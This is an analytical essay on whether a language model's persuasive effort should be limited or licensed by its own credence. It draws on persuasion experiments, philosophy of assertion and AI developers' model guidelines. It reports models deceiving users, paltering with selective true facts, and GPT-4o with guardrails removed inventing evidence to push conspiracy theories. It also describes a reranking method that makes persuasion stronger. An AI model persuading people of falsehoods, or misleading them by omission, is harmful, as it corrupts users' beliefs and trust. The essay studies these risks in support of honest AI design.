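# Tying a Language Model's Persuasion to What the Model Itself Believes

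## What it would mean to tie persuasion to a model's own belief

A credence gate is a proposed rule that ties how hard a language model tries to persuade someone of a claim to how probable the model considers that claim. The model would argue firmly for claims it considers highly probable and hold back on claims it doubts. Interest in the idea comes largely from experiments in which chatbots moved people toward false beliefs about as easily as toward true ones.

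Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Apollo Moon landings were probably staged, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the claim that astronauts really landed. The gate then lets the model argue for that claim. The model can bring up the rock samples, answer the user's point about the waving flag, and return to the subject if the user remains unconvinced. Later the same user says they are unsure about the "chemtrails" theory, which holds that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The model gives this claim a probability of 0.01, so the gate prevents it from trying to persuade the user that the theory is true, however receptive the user seems and however good a case the model could write.

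A model with a credence of 0.01 in chemtrails has a credence of 0.99 that they don't exist, so it may argue against them as hard as it argued for the moon landings. Intermediate credences are more awkward. If the user asks whether a higher minimum wage will reduce employment in their town and the model's credence is 0.6, the gate would limit it to laying out the considerations and saying which way it leans, without pressing the user to agree.

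### Models, credence and calibration

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes large language models as machine-learning models trained, often on hundreds of billions of words, to predict patterns in how people use language. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same question can produce different answers. Between input and output, the model computes, layer by layer, long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model can record or alter them while it runs.

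Credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a speaker or model gives to a claim being true. It differs from the probability a model gives to the next word. A model continuing a conspiracy pamphlet will give high probability to conspiratorial words because such pamphlets tend to contain them, even if it gives the pamphlet's claims low credence. Philosophers used subjective probabilities to represent people's beliefs long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots; *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) cites work by Spohn and Lewis from the 1970s and 1980s.

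Calibration is the match between credence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for every value *p*,

P(claim is true | the model's credence in it is *p*) = *p*.

If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred claims to which it assigns a credence of 0.8 should be true. But if half the claims on a list are true, a model could assign 0.5 to every one and be perfectly calibrated, and a credence gate could not use those numbers to separate the true claims from the false ones. For the gate to work, the model must also assign high credences to most true claims and low credences to most false ones.

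### The three steps of a credence gate

1. Read the credence. Some procedure takes the disputed claim and estimates the model's credence in it, *p*. It can put the question to the model many times and count the answers, ask the model for a figure, or work from the activations. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is an example of asking: it has the model sort its own earlier answer into one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale.
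2. Map the credence to an effort level. A fixed function *g* turns *p* into a level of persuasive effort, *e* = *g*(*p*). Persuasive effort means how hard the model tries to change someone's mind, whether or not it succeeds.
3. Write the reply at that level. The simplest way is to add an instruction to the model's prompt, for example to state a view once and not return to it.

The ordinary level, *e*₀, is the effort the model would make with no gate. In the limit version of the gate, *g*(*p*) never exceeds *e*₀ and falls below it when *p* is low. In the licence version, *g*(*p*) also falls for doubted claims, but it rises above *e*₀ when *p* is close to 1. In an invented example, the model does not argue for a claim when *p* is below 0.5, and it gives its view with reasons, once, when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the limit version returns the model to its ordinary manner, while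 the licence version has it give more arguments and keep going when the user objects. For the claim that the Moon landings happened, the limit version changes nothing, while the licence version makes the model push harder than it does today. The mechanism does not settle the moral question of whether high credence entitles a speaker to push harder.

The first step has to measure how likely the model thinks the claim is to be true, rather than how well the model could defend it. The two can differ widely. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked several models, after each answer, how likely the answer was to be factually correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. When the models gave deceptive answers, they reported more commitment to defending those answers than belief that they were correct. Human readers compared pairs of deceptive answers without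 seeing the scores, and in 78% of the pairs they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment score. A gate that measured commitment by mistake would therefore let through some of the most convincing falsehoods.

### Why anyone would want one

Current AI models can be more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first two, AI systems moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points relative to a control conversation. They beat world-championship debaters by 6.0 points, and still led by 4.1 after the debaters had practised against the AI with a coaching tool. In a separate experiment, AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

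The AI was also better at raising money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore had little lasting effect on attitudes, but many people talk to these systems every day.

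Persuasive power of this size is more worrying because the evidence suggests that listeners mostly cannot filter out falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Experience helps only when someone gives listeners the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students five conversations with GPT-4.5 about reasoning questions. In the first four, the assistant argued either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation became warier of the assistant that had misled them, which won them over 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, compared with 95% for the reliable one. Without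 that feedback, the misleading assistant won students over 89% of the time and the reliable one 90%.

In the first conversation of the same study, which covered questions the students felt sure about, the assistant succeeded 84% of the time when it argued for a true answer against the student's own and 57% when it argued for a false one. People who know something about a subject, or at least feel confident about it, resist falsehood better, but they seldom ask a chatbot about what they already know.

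Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether AI persuasion favours the truth, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Their three preregistered experiments involved 2,724 Americans in total and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory. Participants could send it up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

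| Version of GPT-4o | People | Change after arguing against the theory | Change after arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails removed | 1,092 | −12.1 points | +13.7 points |
| Ordinary guardrails | 814 | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Ordinary guardrails, told to use only accurate facts | 818 | −11.2 points | +4.8 points |

With the guardrails removed and explicit permission to invent evidence, GPT-4o was as good at creating belief in conspiracy theories as at dispelling it; the small difference was not statistically significant. One participant's belief in chemtrails rose from 49 to 99. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case in favour. But people's trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted the conspiracy than after one that debunked it.

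OpenAI's ordinary guardrails made no significant difference to any of this, including the model's willingness to argue for the theories. That result doesn't necessarily apply to all chatbots, since models differ in what they will argue for. FAR.AI, a research organisation whose staff include some of Costello's co-authors, reports in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that many leading models will try to persuade users of harmful things when prompted. It singles out the Claude models and Llama 3.1 8b as better behaved.

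The damage was at least reversible. In the experiment without guardrails, Costello and colleagues followed the pro-conspiracy conversation with a second one in which an AI corrected the false claims. Belief in the conspiracy then fell by 17.7 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

A plain instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" did much more than the guardrails. It cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by more than half and left the effect of arguing against one roughly intact. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not really advocate the theory as instructed. A reading of 60 such conversations showed that the model often started on the conspiracy's side but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Even when the model complied, its arguments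 for conspiracies were about two-thirds less effective than under ordinary guardrails.

This last experiment is the encouraging one for a credence gate. Changing only the prompt raised the average accuracy of the model's claims in favour of conspiracies from 77 to 90 out of 100, as rated by an automated fact-checker. GPT-4o must already have had usable information about which of its claims were false, and a gate depends on that information. But famous conspiracy theories are an easy case because the public record is full of rebuttals to them. The result does not show that a model can tell true claims from false ones on an obscure point of tax law.

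In the conversations behind the remaining 4.8 points, most of the model's claims were true, but it misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which psychologists call paltering. An accuracy rule that checks each fact separately will miss this. A credence gate would check the model's credence in the conclusion, here the chemtrails theory as a whole, and a low credence would stop the advocacy even if every supporting fact were correct. Costello and colleagues did not measure GPT-4o's credence in the theories it promoted, so this advantage is an inference from how the gate would work and still needs testing.

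### An honest system and a truthful one

Accuracy rules and credence gates aim at different properties. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave the standard account of the difference. A truthful system states only what is true. An honest system states only what it believes. They add a third term, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are all true. For any statement S:

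- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A credence gate supplies a graded form of honesty, and only for the conclusion the model argues for, but it doesn't make the model's beliefs true. A model that assigns a credence of 0.95 to an outdated drug dosage will pass the gate and honestly argue for the wrong dose. Good calibration limits such errors but can't eliminate them, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about one in twenty of the claims it holds at 0.95.

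Evans and colleagues thought that enforcing honesty alone would be insufficient, and their reasons also apply to the gate. It is unclear what counts as a belief in a system such as GPT-3. They suggest ascribing beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour, which is a demanding test for any reading of credence. A developer could also escape the rule by building a system whose beliefs nobody can read. And if training rewards a system both for honesty and for some false statement, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". In a gated model, credence would drift upward on whatever claims training rewards the model for promoting.

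Evans and colleagues preferred a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. Checking a statement against the world avoids the puzzle about beliefs, but it requires somebody who knows or can find out what is true, and there is often no such person in the middle of a conversation about a disputed matter. The model's own credence is available then, which is the main practical argument for using it. The two approaches also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Evans and colleagues allow that a statement more than 50% likely to be true could still be unacceptable if the system delivered it with much more confidence than it deserved, and a credence gate would be meant to prevent that kind of mismatch.

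### What researchers have built so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built and tested a complete credence gate, which is a system that reads a model's credence in a disputed claim and uses it to set how hard the model argues with a person. Several groups have built parts of one.

The closest work adjusts how sure a model sounds. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Miao and Ungar trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations whether its answer was right, then altered the activations to bring the model's stated confidence closer to that estimate. This method uses a reading of the model's credence to change its output, but the output is a confidence report rather than an argument meant to persuade someone. *Not One Belief* also describes a task by Kumaran in which a model answers a question, reports its confidence, and later decides whether to give the answer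 to a user or abstain. Altering the activations associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. This affects what the model tells the user, but only through a binary choice to answer or abstain.

Other studies involve argument, but they either leave out the person being persuaded or don't control how hard the model argues. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trained models to attach calibrated confidence scores from 0 to 10 to their answers and to use one another's scores, but the models debated only among themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* measured models' beliefs before they argued, but didn't use the results to adjust their effort. Asad and colleagues used low reported belief as a sign of deception. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored up to 0.99 when the researchers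 had told the model to deceive and up to 0.89 when deception arose without such an instruction. It could be used to gate a model's persuasion, though in their experiments it only flagged answers the model had already written.

The last step is writing at a chosen level of effort. The closest precedent is the accuracy instruction that Costello and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, which changed how persuasive the model was with real people. But they used the same instruction for every claim, regardless of the model's credence in it.

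## Belief as a limit on persuasion and belief as a licence for it

The question of whether high credence entitles someone to push harder applies to all speakers. Philosophers have mostly studied the narrower question of what condition a person must meet before asserting something, meaning stating it flatly as true. They call the proposed answers norms of assertion. These norms concern single statements rather than sustained persuasion, but anyone who argues sincerely for a claim also asserts it, so a norm that rules out asserting a claim also rules out sincerely arguing for it.

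### What the norms of assertion require

Three norms bear most directly on the credence gate:

- Belief norm: one should assert *p* only if one believes *p*.
- Knowledge norm: one should assert *p* only if one knows *p*.
- Reasonable-belief norm: one should assert *p* only if it is reasonable for one to believe *p*.

Vollet (2020) surveys the main proposals and lists Bach as a defender of the belief norm, Timothy Williamson of the knowledge norm, and Jennifer Lackey among those who require reasonableness or justification.

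Williamson supports the knowledge norm with a lottery example. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets, and the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. A friend who knows only this has a credence of 0.999999 that your ticket lost. It would still be wrong for the friend to tell you flatly "Your ticket lost", and Williamson's explanation is that the friend doesn't know it. If he is right, a very high credence is not enough for assertion, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9, or even 0.999, would let a model argue for claims it shouldn't assert. Knowledge also requires truth, which a model's credence can't guarantee. A credence gate therefore enforces something like the belief norm, with a number in place of a yes-or-no belief.

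In all three norms, "only if" introduces a condition that a speaker must meet before asserting *p*. A speaker who fails it should keep quiet or say something weaker. The limit version has the same structure. The licence version needs a different rule, that a speaker whose credence is high enough may press the claim harder than usual. That rule does not follow from any of the three norms, just as "drive only if you are sober" does not permit a sober driver to speed.

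The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes several philosophers who relax the usual reading of the norms as conditions of permission. Mehta treats knowledge as the standard for a successful assertion, and John Turri once proposed that rational belief is enough to make an assertion permissible while knowledge makes it a good one. Neither proposal supports the licence version, because asserting something well is different from asserting it forcefully.

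A defender of the licence could strengthen the case with Williamson's assumption that assertion has only one norm, because a speaker who satisfied that norm would then break no rule of assertion. But many philosophers reject the assumption, which Keith DeRose called "little more than an item of faith". Even those who accept it allow that other standards apply to assertions for other reasons. A true and well-supported statement can still be cruel, or can repeat for the tenth time something the listener has rejected.

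Turri also made the proposal that most resembles a credence gate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he ranked conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing on a "credibility index", with each act requiring more credibility than the last. A model that followed this scheme would conjecture at moderate credence and guarantee only at very high credence. Still, the scheme only sets a minimum for each act, so a speaker who is in a position to guarantee that the Moon landings happened does nothing wrong by merely asserting it.

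Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) instead considers the speaker's character and describes two virtues, sincerity and accuracy. Sincerity is saying what one actually believes, and accuracy is taking the trouble to get one's beliefs right. Accuracy in this sense depends on how carefully someone investigates, not on whether the resulting belief is true. A credence gate enforces only a kind of sincerity, so accuracy has to come from the model's training and any checking the model does before it answers.

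### Three test cases

The gate gives questionable results for some speakers, and the norms help to show why.

| Speaker | Meets the belief norm? | Meets the knowledge norm? | Meets the reasonable-belief norm? | Effect of a credence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher who teaches evolution without believing it | No | No | Yes | Silences the teacher |
| A sincere crank | Yes | No | No | Lets the crank argue |
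| A well-informed speaker with a credence of 0.6 | Probably not | No | Probably not | Allows a mild statement |

The teacher example comes from Lackey's *Norms of Assertion* (2007). Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade, believes in creationism on faith. She recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion and argues that Stella does nothing wrong. If Lackey is right, both the belief norm and the knowledge norm are false. Some defenders of the knowledge norm reply that acceptance is distinct from belief, and that Stella may accept evolution for teaching purposes whatever she believes privately.

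A credence gate would stop Stella from arguing for evolution and, if credence were the only test, allow her to argue for creationism. A language model could end up in the same position if its training text repeated a popular myth so often that its credence in the expert view fell to 0.3, even though it could still summarise the evidence for that view correctly. The gate would then stop the model from arguing for the better-supported view.

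The obvious remedy is to let such a speaker report the evidence, but this opens a loophole. Stella could pass the gate by saying that biologists overwhelmingly accept human evolution, because her credence in that claim is close to 1. But a model that doubts chemtrails can also be sure that many people report seeing them, and a series of such reports can amount to paltering. So the gate would still have to check the conclusion a reply leads the reader towards.

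The crank has the opposite problem. Suppose an amateur inventor sincerely believes, with a credence of 0.98, that a machine in the garage produces more energy than it consumes, but has done nothing to justify the belief. Both versions of the gate let the inventor argue, but the limit version merely fails to help, while the licence version makes things worse.

Suppose one speaker has read everything available on whether a higher minimum wage will reduce employment in a particular town, and gives it a probability of 0.6. Another has read one study and gives it 0.95. A rule that ties persuasion to belief restrains the first speaker and lets the second argue at full strength, although most people would rather hear from the first. The probability shows which way the evidence points and how far, but not how much evidence there is, so someone who had read almost nothing could also arrive at 0.6.

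Restraint is partly right here, because someone whose credence is 0.6 should not try to make other people certain. But that speaker still has good reason to argue that the evidence leaves the matter open. A user who is sure that the higher wage will destroy jobs and a user who is sure that it won't are both overconfident, and a well-informed model should try to move both towards the middle. A gate based only on the original claim would keep the model's effort low in both conversations, because the model's credence is 0.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. The gate works better if it also uses the model's credence in the claim "the evidence does not settle this", which might be 0.95.

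### The argument for the licence version

Since the norms of assertion don't supply a licence, its defenders need another argument. The most natural one appeals to consequences:

1. When the model is very sure of a claim, the claim is usually true.
2. Many people hold false beliefs that are costly to themselves or others, including on matters where the model is sure of the truth.
3. More persuasive effort changes more minds.
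4. Therefore, if the model argues harder for the claims it is sure of, more people will hold true beliefs on matters where errors are costly.

The first premise may hold across all the claims a model is sure of but fail for the ones it argues about. The model argues when a user disagrees, and users are more likely to disagree when the model is wrong about something they know well, such as their own job or town. Suppose a calibrated model makes 1,000 claims with a credence of 0.95, so that 950 are true and 50 are false. If users dispute 10% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, they dispute 95 true claims and 30 false ones. The model is then right in only 76% of its disputes, compared with 95% of its claims overall. These figures are invented, and the effect would reverse if users were more likely to dispute true claims than false ones, as they probably are with famous conspiracy theories.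 But the licence applies to disputed claims, so its defenders need to know how often a confident model is right when people disagree with it.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that because of technical difficulties in training, it is plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with debaters and canvassers suggest that AI is already gaining this persuasive ability. If reliability doesn't improve as quickly, the licence version makes a model more persuasive about the errors it is surest of.

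The second premise is hard to deny in general, since false beliefs lead people to refuse effective treatments and lose savings to frauds. It is less clear how much of this harm a licence would prevent. Many harmful disagreements are about values, or about forecasts on which a calibrated model would be unsure, and the licence would never apply to them. Where the facts are well established, ordinary effort already achieves a good deal, as it did when GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, so the licence's only benefit would be whatever extra effort added.

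As for the third premise, extra effort may change minds without making people better at telling what is true. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that highly persuasive AI arguments undermine our warrant for beliefs formed through argument, by supplying an "undercutting defeater". This is a reason to doubt that some evidence supports a conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion false. If you learn that red lights are shining on a wall, its red appearance is no longer good evidence that it is red, though it still might be. Similarly, if an AI can argue just as convincingly for a falsehood, being convinced by its argument is no longer good evidence that the conclusion is true. Someone whom a model has pushed into a correct belief about vaccines may therefore have little justification for it. The article also warns that such systems could intensify motivated reasoning,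 because people could obtain a strong argument for whatever they already wanted to believe.

This objection depends on what the extra effort consists of. If the model provides evidence the user can check, the user's justification doesn't rest on having found the model convincing. It does if the model merely repeats itself or chooses the framing that works best on that user. A licence limited to checkable evidence would avoid much of the problem, but it would also give up some of the persuasive power that made a licence attractive.

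Even if all three premises are true, they show only that persuasion would be beneficial, not that the model has a right to persuade. A doctor who is sure, and correct, that a patient should stop smoking may say so plainly and explain why. Most people would still object if the doctor raised it at every turn of an unrelated conversation, and would object more if the doctor were talking to a hundred million patients. A defender of the licence therefore needs a fourth premise, that this benefit outweighs the user's claim to be left to decide. That premise is easier to accept when a mistake would hurt other people, or when the user has asked the model to argue back.

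The limit version does not need most of this. Its supporters need only assume that claims the model gives low credence are false more often than other claims, and that not pressing them does little harm. When the limit is wrong, as it is with Stella, the model misses a chance to persuade someone of a truth, but the user can still ask what the evidence is.

### Effort as a signal

Both versions of the gate would also change what people can infer from how a model argues. If users know that a model argues hard only when its credence is high, they can take its vigour as a sign that it is sure. People already treat one another this way. When a friend who rarely insists on anything insists that you see a doctor, the insistence is a reason to go, in addition to the friend's arguments.

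The signal could be useful, but listeners can easily count it twice. Suppose a user begins at 0.5 on some claim, and the model's arguments taken by themselves would justify moving to 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1. From the model's vigour the user infers that its credence is 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the model is calibrated and the user has no information that it lacks, the user should now be at 0.95. The model has already taken its own arguments into account in reaching that figure, so they add nothing further. A user who treats the arguments and the vigour as independent evidence will multiply the odds:

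3 × 19 = 57, or a credence of 57/58 ≈ 0.98.

This user thinks the risk of error is about 1.7% when it is 5%. Everyone who reasons this way ends up more certain than the model.

The limit version also gives users a signal, but mostly one of doubt. A user who knows the rule can infer doubt when the model gives its view once and drops the subject. Users could double count this signal too, which would make them too ready to dismiss claims the model merely leans towards. An argument at ordinary strength is weaker evidence of what the model believes, because ungated models argue that way about everything.

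Users can treat a model's vigorous argument as testimony only if they also know which models have a gate. A model without one can argue vigorously for anything, and it would benefit from the reputation that gated models had earned. Users are unlikely to notice the difference on their own. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who weren't given the right answers followed a misleading assistant about as often as a reliable one.

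The model can pass on the same information more simply by saying how sure it is. If it says "I'd put this at about 95%", the user learns everything that arguing forcefully would convey about the model's credence, and can discount the figure or ask what it is based on. Extra arguments may still be worth giving for their content. But once the model has stated its credence, arguing more forcefully adds pressure without adding information. This seems the best reason to prefer the limit version even when the model is well calibrated.

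### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It includes a version of the belief norm, that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Claude should also convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when its view conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. This supports the belief norm against Lackey. Stella could still teach her lesson under another rule in the document, which lets Claude answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, and a teacher could explain what evolutionary theory says about human origins in the same way.

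These rules cover sincere assertions, where Claude speaks for itself, but not persuasive essays that a user has requested, because Claude and the user both know that such an essay doesn't express Claude's own view.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "wary of actively promoting its own views" because it talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. That reason holds however sure Claude is, so high credence does not license it to promote a view. Claude may still share its views and say that some things are false, and it may not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic cowardice". They also rule out selective emphasis and technically true statements that create a false impression, which would cover the paltering that Costello and colleagues observed.

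The constitution is therefore much closer to treating belief as a limit on persuasion than as a licence for it. Claude's expressed confidence is supposed to rise and fall with its credence, but its effort to win people over is supposed to stay modest even when it is sure of a claim. The honesty section sets no numerical threshold and leaves the application to Claude's judgment. Anthropic asks for further restraint on political matters. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage expressing the hope that people across the political spectrum will see Claude as fair and even-handed.

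OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described this as not steering users with an agenda.

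Under this rule, the user's request allows the model to take a side. A model could be 99% sure of something and still have no reason to campaign for it unprompted. The Spec is therefore also closer to treating belief as a limit on persuasion, although it ties the model's advocacy to its credence less directly than Anthropic's honesty rules do.

OpenAI has also rejected the motive behind the licence version. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. A model that set out on its own initiative to correct people's harmful false beliefs would be pursuing that goal autonomously. The new Spec develops the same idea in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). According to that passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines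 human agency by substituting its own judgment", and its proper role is to raise relevant considerations and help the user reflect. The passage concerns people's wishes more than their factual beliefs, but a model that followed it would have little justification for pressing a user who had heard the evidence and still disagreed.

Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution's preface that its models don't always behave as the document describes, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has admitted the same about the new Spec.

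## What persuasive effort consists of, and whether it already follows belief

To argue harder, a model can change at least five things in what it writes. Suppose a user with a cold tells the model that some leftover antibiotics will clear it up. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't act on viruses, so the model has a credence of 0.99 that the antibiotics won't help. The table gives a low and a high setting for each of the five.

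| Part of effort | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the matter unasked | Waits until the user asks about the tablets | Brings them up when the user wants a soup recipe |
| Number of facts and arguments | Gives one reason | Gives ten reasons, with figures |
| Confident wording | "They probably won't help" | "They will do absolutely nothing" |
| Persistence after pushback | Drops the subject when the user disagrees | Answers every objection and comes back to the point |
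| Leaving out contrary evidence | Mentions that antibiotics can help if a bacterial infection follows the cold | Leaves this out |

A credence gate could set these parts separately. For example, it might let the model give ten reasons but stop it from returning to the subject once the user has disagreed. A sensible gate would keep the omission of contrary evidence at its lowest setting for every claim, because even a credence of 0.99 doesn't justify hiding what the user needs to check the claim. It would vary only the other four parts.

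Researchers know less about some parts of persuasive effort than others. Persuasion experiments usually instruct the model to persuade from its first message, so they provide little evidence of how often a model raises an issue without being asked. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o misled people by leaving out context, but they did not vary how much it left out.

### Telling effort from success

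Counting changed minds is a poor measure of a model's persuasive effort, because a model can argue hard with a stubborn user and change nothing. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures attempts instead. It defines a persuasion attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. In its test, one model tries to persuade a second model, which plays a user who starts out almost sure that a claim is false. A third model labels each of the persuader's messages, in context, as an attempt or not. Its labels matched the majority view of three human labellers in 84% of a sample that the researchers weighted towards hard cases.

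A judge of this kind could check whether a gate had stopped a model's advocacy when it should have, but it is much worse at distinguishing degrees of effort. Kowal and colleagues told persuaders to argue at randomly chosen intensities and had the judge identify the intended intensity. On the coarsest scale, the judge was correct for 86% of GPT-4o's messages and 70% of those from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On a 100-level scale, it was correct for 2% and 1%, compared with 1% for random guessing, and it kept choosing certain values, such as 85.

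The problem may come from the persuading models as much as the judge, since a model may be unable to write in 100 distinguishable degrees of forcefulness. Either way, a gate that sets effort at 0.73 cannot reliably produce a reply at that level or confirm that it got one. Two or three levels would work better, each tied to something countable, such as the number of arguments or the number of times the model returns to the subject.

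In the same experiments, Kowal and colleagues let conversations run for ten rounds. Persuasion attempts were very common at first and then became rarer, even though the model was still instructed to persuade. The conversation drifted to side issues, or the model began flattering the user. The researchers didn't measure the model's credence, so there is no evidence that the decline came from doubt. A licence that required persistence would have to counteract this drift, while a limit on persistence might seldom apply in long conversations.

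### Facts and arguments do most of the work

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on which parts of persuasive effort change minds. The project was earlier and larger than the contests with debaters and canvassers, and had the same first author. Its three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging seven turns. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

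Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The most effective was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.60 points. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.34, so the facts-and-evidence prompt was 27% more effective. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

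Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift the listener most. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. In principle, a gate could use the second model's predictions to send the least persuasive draft when the persuader doubts a claim.

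The methods that made the model more persuasive also tended to increase the number of checkable factual claims it made. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of additional persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, but it appeared whether the extra claims came from a prompt, from training or from the choice of model.

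More claims also meant less accurate ones. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a persuader combined the most effective settings of everything they had tested:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
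| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation and 6.6 in one designed for maximum effect.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' study, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate did weaken its case for conspiracy theories, probably because few true facts support such theories, whereas many support most political positions.

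These results are a problem for the licence version. Its most natural form lets a model give more arguments when it is sure of a conclusion, and a model that gives more arguments will probably state more falsehoods, even if the conclusion is true. A gate that checks only the model's credence in the conclusion won't detect those falsehoods, so the gate would also need to check each supporting claim.

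For the limit version, restricting the number of arguments is probably most effective. But a user who asks about an uncertain question usually wants more facts, and a cap on the total would remove useful information along with the persuasive pressure. The cap should instead apply to how many more arguments the model gives for one side than for the other. A model with a credence of 0.6 could then give eight facts, as long as they were a fair selection.

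### Confident wording

Liu, Salvi and colleagues examined the effect of tone in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). In their main experiment, people took a two-choice quiz and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to succeed, tried to talk them into an answer the researchers had assigned. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human persuader. Claude was more persuasive whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

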